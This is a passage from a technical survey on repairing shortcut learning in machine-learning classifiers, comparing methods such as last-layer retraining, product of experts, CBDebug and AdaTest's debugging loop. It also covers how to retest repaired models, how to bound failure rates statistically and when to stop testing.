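Ravuru and Srivastava compared most of these repairs on BERT. For toxic comments, they measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups (toxic or non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities). For language inference, they used HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, though the second sentence follows from the first in only half of the pairs. They also measured worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, with groups defined by label and negation. The figures are averages over three training runs.

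| Repair | CivilComments, worst group | HANS | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| Last layer on balanced groups (DFR) | 71.8% | No real gain | 37.9% |
| Whole model on balanced groups | 67.0% | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| Product of experts, rare groups weighted up | 64.7% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 59.6% | 73.9% |
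| JTT | Not tested | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Erasing directions (LEACE) | 65.4% | 57.3% | 35.2% |

SCER retrains the model with a penalty on directions linked to the shortcut and extra attention to the group with the most errors.

On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer worked best. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, close to the 70.1% previously published for DFR with hand-labelled groups, so UNMASK's rules seem to be a reasonable substitute for the labels. But average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy improved even more, from 55.7% to 72.1%.

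The ranking reversed on language inference. The weighted product of experts raised the HANS score by 12.6 points, while retraining the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 24 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT already separates toxic from non-toxic comments well, so retraining the last layer is enough, whereas the inference shortcuts are spread over three labels in a way that a frozen network can't correct. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

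Even the best repair left much of the problem in place. HANS includes pairs in which the second sentence is a run of consecutive words from the first but does not follow from it. BERT classified 1.4% of these pairs correctly before the repair and 19.3% after it. The weighted product of experts had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on HANS across training runs, so its lead of about one point over the plain version is weak evidence that it works better.

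Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut doesn't guarantee better answers. Ravuru and Srivastava removed the shortcut features from BERT models for language inference before and after last-layer retraining. The removal changed the models' probabilities about 62% less after retraining, but the retrained models did badly on MultiNLI's worst group. The new last layer apparently used the shortcuts less without using anything good in their place.

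Some versions of the repair are also unstable. DFR's original recipe uses a penalty that sets many of the last layer's weights to zero. With this penalty, BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three training runs, while RoBERTa's stayed within half a point of 87.4%.

The choice of groups also matters. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava built the CivilComments groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels. All ten were insults, so none of the groups involved an identity, and last-layer retraining reached only 64.8%. With a product of experts, however, these single-word features reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's features.

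### Deleting a concept from a concept bottleneck model

The final layer of a concept bottleneck model uses only scores for concepts that a person can understand. In PIP-Net, each concept is a type of small image patch, which a person can recognise from examples. In Post-hoc CBM, the concepts are phrases such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest". If a bird classifier uses "forest", a person can delete that concept by setting its weights to zero.

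Enouen and Galhotra (2025) explain in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that deleting concepts may not remove the shortcut. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information. The model may also have neglected the relevant concepts, so it has little else to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining doesn't solve this, because the shortcut still improves accuracy on the training data. In their experiment, the retrained bird classifier started using "bamboo", a background concept that had not previously been among its main ones.

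Their method, CBDebug, turns a person's deletions into information about each training picture:

1. A person marks the unwanted concepts.
2. The program records the scores of those concepts for every training picture. These scores take the place of group labels.
3. It makes a copy of the data in which it has shuffled the labels, so that labels and scores are unrelated. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a given pair of label and scores comes from the shuffled copy.
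4. It gives each picture the weight *p*/(1 − *p*). If a combination is twice as common in the shuffled copy as in the real data, *p* is 2/3 and the weight is 2.
5. It alters some of the low-weight pictures, which tend to fit the shortcut, by adding an unwanted concept while keeping the label. For example, it may blend a picture of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.
6. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

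The weights for Waterbirds show how well the marked concepts substitute for real group labels. The expected numbers and ideal weights below follow from the group sizes, and the last column gives CBDebug's average weights for one participant.

| Group | Pictures | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | CBDebug's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
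| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. After weighting, water is the background for about 61% of the waterbirds and 12% of the landbirds, compared with 95% and 5% before. Some correlation probably remains because the concept scores measure the background imperfectly. The alterations in step 5 are meant to weaken it further.

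Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in both types of model. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds changed as follows:

| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug without altered pictures | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| Full CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deletion alone made Post-hoc CBM worse, perhaps because that model used only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200. CBDebug helped both models, but its results for Post-hoc CBM had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the table doesn't show whether the altered pictures helped that model. The students also agreed much less about which phrases to delete (51%) than about which image patches (98%).

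Enouen and Galhotra then had GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than people, judge the phrases. On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A person can mark a concept only for the whole task, which is a limitation because the concept may be a shortcut for one class and relevant to another.

### Other ways to use human feedback

CBDebug belongs to an older line of work in which people review and correct a model's explanations. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 such studies of language models. The studies used the corrections in three ways.

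Some studies let people change the model's parameters directly. In one study of a simple word-counting classifier, the program raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that a person said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other. This is fast, but it works only if people can understand the parameters. Other studies changed the training data. In one, crowdworkers looked at explanations of ten predictions and marked words that shouldn't matter, and the researchers removed those words from the data and retrained the model. The model did better on new data after each of three rounds. A third group changed the training procedure, for example by switching off features that people judged irrelevant and retraining the rest.

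Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that had tested which of these approaches suits which task or model. They also note that people tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the others, and that people without training are poor at setting exact weights. Corrections that each improve a single prediction can together make the model worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend combining feedback from several people and letting them check it before the program applies it.

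*Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, presented by Chai, Qi and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, applies human feedback to images. Crowdworkers looked at heatmaps for 240 pictures and named the object that had misled the classifier and an object it should have used. In one example, the classifier had mistaken an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the better clue was a camera. An image generator then produced pictures of art studios containing cameras. The program prioritized generated pictures that the classifier was unsure about and that did not resemble the misleading objects.

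On 12 types of indoor scene, adding 1,500 of these pictures raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. Adding 1,500 generated pictures without this selection gave 86.4%, slightly worse than adding none. When GPT-4, rather than people, named the objects, accuracy was 87.4%.

These results are weak evidence that the method removes shortcuts, because Chai and colleagues report only average accuracy. A camera isn't part of what makes a room an art studio, so the added pictures could teach the classifier a new shortcut. Chai and colleagues also count it as a success that the frequencies of objects in the training pictures moved closer to those in the validation pictures. This closer match would raise validation accuracy even if the objects were shortcuts in both sets.

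### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it needs | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training on failed tests | Failed tests with correct labels, original data, ability to train the model | The tests are few or all have the same label |
| Collecting similar examples | Some failures, a large pool of data, full retraining | The pool contains few exceptions or many wrong labels |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training data, full retraining | The model memorises the rare groups |
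| JTT | Training data, full retraining, usually some group labels to choose settings | The first model makes few mistakes, or makes them for other reasons |
| Product of experts | A way to detect the shortcut in every example, full retraining | Less effective than DFR on toxic comments |
| DFR | A small balanced set, access to the last layer | New weights on a frozen network can't correct the shortcut |
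| Erasing directions | Internal values, examples with and without the feature | The task depends on the same directions |
| CBDebug | A concept bottleneck model, its training data, someone to mark concepts | The marked concepts capture the shortcut poorly |

If developers can detect the shortcut with labels or a rule, retraining the last layer is a sensible first attempt because it takes little compute. They should check worst-group accuracy right away, since it can be very poor after this repair, as it was on MultiNLI. If the repair fails, the evidence from language inference favours retraining the whole model with a product of experts or a similar method. If nobody knows what the shortcut is, developers can still try JTT, ShortcutProbe or a search for similar examples, but all three depend on finding mistakes that expose it. Customers who can only query a model can't use any of these repairs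 unless the provider lets them train it on their own examples.

Reweighting and balancing also need at least a few examples in the data that don't fit the shortcut. If every waterbird is pictured on water, there are no pictures of waterbirds on land to give more weight. Developers then have to collect or create such pictures, or edit the model's representation, as Marks and colleagues did with SHIFT for the profession classifier.

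## Retesting after a repair and deciding when to stop

A repaired model needs testing again because the repair can introduce a new shortcut. This happened after AdaTest's users collected neutral statements about immigration that Microsoft's sentiment service had labeled negative. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained another sentiment model, RoBERTa-Large, on these tests, which all expected the label to be "not negative". The trained model then often labeled even strongly worded sentences, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. It had apparently learned to treat immigration as a sign of neutrality, since none of the added tests contradicted that rule.

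A second round of testing exposed the problem. After training on negative as well as neutral statements about immigration, the model got both kinds right. A repair can also be too narrow. Ribeiro and Lundberg note that a model may do well on the topics it was repaired on but still fail on a related sentence, such as "I have a work visa".

### AdaTest's Debugging Loop

In Ribeiro and Lundberg's Debugging Loop, the user trains the model on the failing tests, searches the repaired model for new failures, and repeats both steps until failures become hard to find.

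The repair method was tested on two RoBERTa-Large models, one for detecting duplicate questions and one for sentiment. The repairs were judged with existing CheckList suites, and a topic counted as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before the repairs, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

For each task, they chose six topics with high failure rates and made two sets of repair data for each topic. One was 50 examples from the topic's CheckList templates. The other came from the Debugging Loop, starting with five examples. The loop averaged 2.83 rounds and 41.6 tests per topic for duplicate questions, and 3.83 rounds and 55.8 tests per topic for sentiment. They trained on equal parts of repair data and original training data, then counted how many topics in the whole suite crossed the 20% line in either direction.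 A topic counted as fixed or broken only if the change was statistically significant.

Data from the full AdaTest loop nearly always fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. Template data often broke other topics, and using up to 500 template examples gave similar results. Data from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break other topics, even though it was more varied than the templates. This suggests that the later rounds mattered, not just the variety of the sentences.

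Later rounds of testing can find mistakes introduced by an earlier repair, as one topic shows. The topic contained duplicate pairs such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable". After training on them, the model also wrongly accepted pairs that used "more" with opposite adjectives, such as "more patient" and "more irritable", as duplicates. It even treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. The CheckList suite had no topic for either mistake, so rerunning it would not have shown them directly.

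Ribeiro and Lundberg also tested the models after repairing all six topics for each task. The other datasets in the table are harder and come from outside the training data. In PAWS, for example, the two questions share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

| Test data | Before repair | Template data | Debugging Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary validation | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
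| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary validation | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The two repairs look the same on ordinary questions but differ by 21 points on PAWS, so a developer who checked only validation accuracy could not have told them apart. Even so, the loop did not solve the problem, given that random guessing would score 50% on PAWS.

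The count of broken topics also leaves out increases in failure rate that stay below the threshold. For example, a topic whose failure rate rises from 1% to 19% doesn't count as broken. The results on other datasets make large hidden losses less likely, but they can't rule out small ones.

The company team that used AdaTest on its email model saw the same pattern. After the team corrected the model on tasks in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week", the model began to label plain facts as tasks, such as "the event will be attended by the dean". The team found and fixed this in the next round. Ribeiro and Lundberg then collected and labelled two datasets from sources the team had not trained on, and measured F1, which combines the share of real tasks found with the share of reported tasks that are real. AdaTest's data raised F1 from 51.4 to 77.3 on one dataset and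 from 54.4 to 76.5 on the other. The team's earlier repair with GPT-3 had reached about 66 on both.

### AdaVision's repair and its control topics

Gao and colleagues tested a similar repair on the image classifier ViT-H/14. They took 30 topics that AdaVision's users had found for six objects, such as bananas next to banana bread, and trained the classifier on 20 pictures from each. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of pictures, which they found in the same web collection using generic descriptions such as "an image of lemon".

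| Test pictures | Before repair | Generic pictures | AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the repaired topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Same topics, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failing topics for the six objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

Generic pictures produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the repaired topics, so about half the gain did not depend on the discovered bugs. On pictures from Google, the generic pictures' share of the gain was slightly less than half. Without this comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from finding the bugs.

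A control topic contains the cue that misled the model, or something similar, but has a different right answer. The classifier had often mistaken lemon tea for consommé, a clear soup. It could stop making this mistake by recognising lemons better or just by predicting "consommé" less often, so Gao and colleagues added pictures of consommé and of black tea without lemon as controls. Similarly, they paired bananas on kitchen counters with microwaves in kitchens, and witches on brooms with witches beside cauldrons.

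Average accuracy on the 19 control topics did not fall (an appendix gives 91.2% instead of 91.9%, still about the same as before), so the classifier probably had not simply become more likely to predict the six objects. Accuracy on a single control topic could still have fallen sharply, because a 15-point drop on one topic would lower the average by only 0.8 points.

Overall ImageNet accuracy is much less sensitive, because it averages over 1,000 classes. If the repaired model had stopped recognising microwaves altogether, the average would have fallen by at most 0.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also ran only one round, so unlike Ribeiro and Lundberg, they didn't search the repaired model for new bugs.

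### Reducing one shortcut can expose another

A model may rely on several shortcuts, and a repair aimed at one can make another more harmful. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which another mole pops up each time the player hits one. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

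The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both cues are unusual. The repair is group DRO, which needs labels for the shortcut.

| Labels used in the repair | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

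Labelling only one shortcut reduced the damage from that shortcut but more than doubled the damage from the other. All three repairs helped on pictures where both cues were unusual, so a tester who looked only at these hardest pictures would have missed the added damage from the unlabelled shortcut.

Repairs that guess the shortcut also reduced one gap while raising another. JTT trains a first model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first model relied mainly on the background, so JTT reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but raised the object gap to 13.3. After two passes, the first model's answers matched both cues about equally often, and JTT reduced the object gap to 5.3 points but raised the background gap to 23.3.

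Li and colleagues reported similar trade-offs on ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding the watermark to test pictures lowered one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training a network on restyled pictures, to reduce its reliance on texture, increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 36. This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point increase represents just three pictures.

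The paper's own repair, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't need shortcut labels for each picture, but developers must already know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

### Why the other shortcut gets worse

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple model that adds up the evidence from each cue. Suppose the type of car contributes 3 points towards the right answer, the background 2 and the object 4. An unusual background or object counts against the right answer instead, and the model is right if the total is positive.

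| Picture | Original model | Background ignored | Object ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues typical | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Unusual background | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Unusual object | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both unusual | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Once the model ignores the background, it misclassifies cars with an unusual object, because the background had been helping to outweigh the object. The object still counts for 4 points, so the model's reliance on it hasn't increased. A fall in accuracy on one group therefore doesn't show that the model relies more on that group's shortcut.

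In this model, the lowest group score never falls when a repair removes another shortcut, though other groups' scores can. A repair doesn't have to remove every shortcut. Ignoring only the object is enough here, because the car's 3 points then outweigh the background's 2.

Alavi found the same pattern on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both shortcuts brought the worst group to 98.2%. In another experiment, Alavi added eight shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and removed four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the remaining shortcuts were misleading. Alavi therefore recommends reporting accuracy for every group, not just the worst one.

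Real repairs can also change how much weight a model gives each cue. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) describes a case in which a penalty meant to reduce reliance on a shortcut moved all the weight onto it, because the shortcut could replace two relevant features. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a repair for several shortcuts at once. It aims to reduce their influence rather than eliminate it, and leaves open how they interact.

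### A retest procedure

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the repair, set aside some tests from each failing topic and record the model's answers to all existing tests.
2. After the repair, run the tests that were set aside and write new ones on the same topic with different wording or pictures.
3. Test control topics that contain the same cue but have a different right answer.
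4. Rerun the old tests and list those that the model passed before and fails now.
5. Measure each group separately and repeat the edits for every known shortcut.
6. Test the model on data from another source.
7. Search the repaired model for new failures, and start another round if there are any.

The old tests form a regression suite. Developers can reuse AdaTest's topics on later versions of a model, which one team that worked with Ribeiro and Lundberg found especially valuable. Retraining can change a few answers by chance, so developers need to check how many regressions occur and where.

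Suppose a repair fixes 30 of 1,000 old tests and breaks 20. Accuracy rises by one point, but McNemar's statistic is (30 − 20)²/50 = 2, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 15 of the 20 broken tests belong to one topic, the repair has probably introduced a new bug there, even though overall accuracy rose.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so retesting on data from another source matters. Gao and colleagues' pictures from Google are a modest version of this check, since they still come from the web. For a medical model, images from a hospital that supplied no training data would be a better check. Steinmann and colleagues point out that tests for known shortcuts don't establish that the model now uses relevant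 features. It may have switched to a shortcut that nobody has tested.

### Why a test used for training no longer counts

If a model was trained on a test, passing it may show only that the model has memorised the answer. Failing it still shows that the repair didn't work, even on a case the model had seen. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that training uses up their tests, because AdaTest makes new ones with little effort. It would be worse to use up a CheckList suite that took people many hours to write.

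*Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites* (Malon, Li and Kruus, 2022) used separate examples for repair and testing. In one experiment, a language-inference model failed every test on a certain kind of "if" sentence. Training it on ten examples raised accuracy on the other 990 to 100%, but accuracy on the original task fell from 83.8% to 81.3%.

They then found 20 examples in the original training data that the model had classified correctly before the repair but now got wrong. They went back to the unrepaired model and trained it on these 20 along with the ten repair examples. Accuracy on the "if" sentences was again 100%, and accuracy on the original task was 84.1%. The procedure took about 25 seconds, compared with three and a half hours for full retraining. It can still lower accuracy on the original task, which fell from 92.5% to 88.5% in one of their sentiment experiments.

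New tests should differ from the repair data in more than a few words. Keeping the test and repair examples separate isn't enough if they all come from one template. Malon and colleagues warn that models easily learn the patterns in such suites, so the perfect score on 990 sentences may not carry over to "if" sentences that people write naturally.

A test can also lose its value without entering the training data. If developers try ten repairs and keep the one that scores best on the regression suite, that score is likely to be too favourable, because it partly reflects luck on those tests. They need to evaluate the chosen repair on tests they did not use to choose it.

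### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a repaired model passes all *n* tests in a topic. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent random draws from the topic, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If a model passes 30 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The bound is 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

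Checking many topics requires more tests per topic. With 50 tests in one topic and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. To be 95% confident about 30 such topics at once, a tester can use the Bonferroni correction, which replaces 0.05 with 0.05/30. The bound for each topic then rises to 12%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so 300 pictures drawn at random from data with the same mix would include only three or four of them. If the model passed all 300, the tester could bound its overall failure rate at 1% but would learn almost nothing about that group. To bound the failure rate for waterbirds on land, the tester has to draw enough pictures from that group.

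### Why adaptively chosen tests break the assumption

AdaTest and AdaVision choose new tests near earlier failures. This is a good way to find bugs, but the tests are neither independent nor a random sample, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to them. Suppose 100 tests consist of ten near-copies of each of ten sentences, and each set of copies passes or fails together. The tester then has only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. The search may also have covered only a part of the topic that the model handles well.

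Repeating the test after each repair makes a false pass more likely, even if every batch is random. A model with a 10% failure rate has about a 4% chance of getting through a batch of 30 tests with no failures. If developers make up to five repairs that have no effect, test each with a new batch, and stop at the first clean one, the chance of a false pass rises to about 19%, well above 5%. Developers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many final tests they will run and dividing the 5% among them.

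Software testers face the same difficulty with fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats the search for new program behaviour like an ecologist's search for new species, and examines the bias that arises when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose its next inputs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes later stopping rules. Some estimate the risk of stopping too early, and others estimate how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to reach.

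### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Developers often release a model that still has some failures, so they also need to know how likely users are to encounter a new kind. They can estimate this with an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the kinds of failure seen exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

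Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this to software releases. They estimate the chance of meeting an undiscovered defect as

*s*/*n*

where *s* is the number of defects seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. For a model, suppose a tester tries 1,000 inputs drawn at random from real use, finds 40 failures and sorts them into topics, six of which contain a single failure. The estimated chance that the next input fails in a new way is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. The denominator has to include the inputs that the model got right. Dividing by the 40 failures would give 15%, which is the chance that the next failure is of a new kind.

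The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it averaged 29.3% when the true figure averaged 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the simulated samples. The estimate also requires inputs that represent real use, so a developer can't calculate it from AdaTest's topics. With models, people may also disagree about which failures belong to the same topic.

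### When to stop

In AdaTest's experiments, the user stopped when failures became hard to find. This is practical but depends on the tester's patience and the tests the language model generates. For known or suspected shortcuts, Alavi proposes a more formal rule of continuing until no proposed edit changes the model's score significantly more than a harmless edit does.

A tester who checks only whether the answer changes may stop too early. In the car example, the original model scores 9 on a typical picture. Changing only the background lowers the score to 5, and changing only the object lowers it to 1. The answer stays right in both cases, even though the model uses both cues. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, a rule based on changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, while the rule based on scores found all eight.

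The harmless edit used for comparison must be the same kind as the edit being tested. When Alavi used small changes such as mirroring or cropping for comparison, the procedure wrongly flagged 10 of 30 edits that should have made no difference, such as replacing one land background with another. Using edits like the background replacement for comparison instead removed all ten false alarms. Even then, the rule covers only shortcuts for which someone has proposed an edit.

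Developers can search adaptively until a round yields few new topics, then use random tests from each important group to estimate the remaining failure rate. They still have to decide what rate is acceptable, since an error that is tolerable in sorting holiday photographs may not be in reading X-rays. The final random tests must not have influenced the search or the repair. If developers train on a bug that these tests reveal, they will need a new set of random tests the next time they decide whether to stop.
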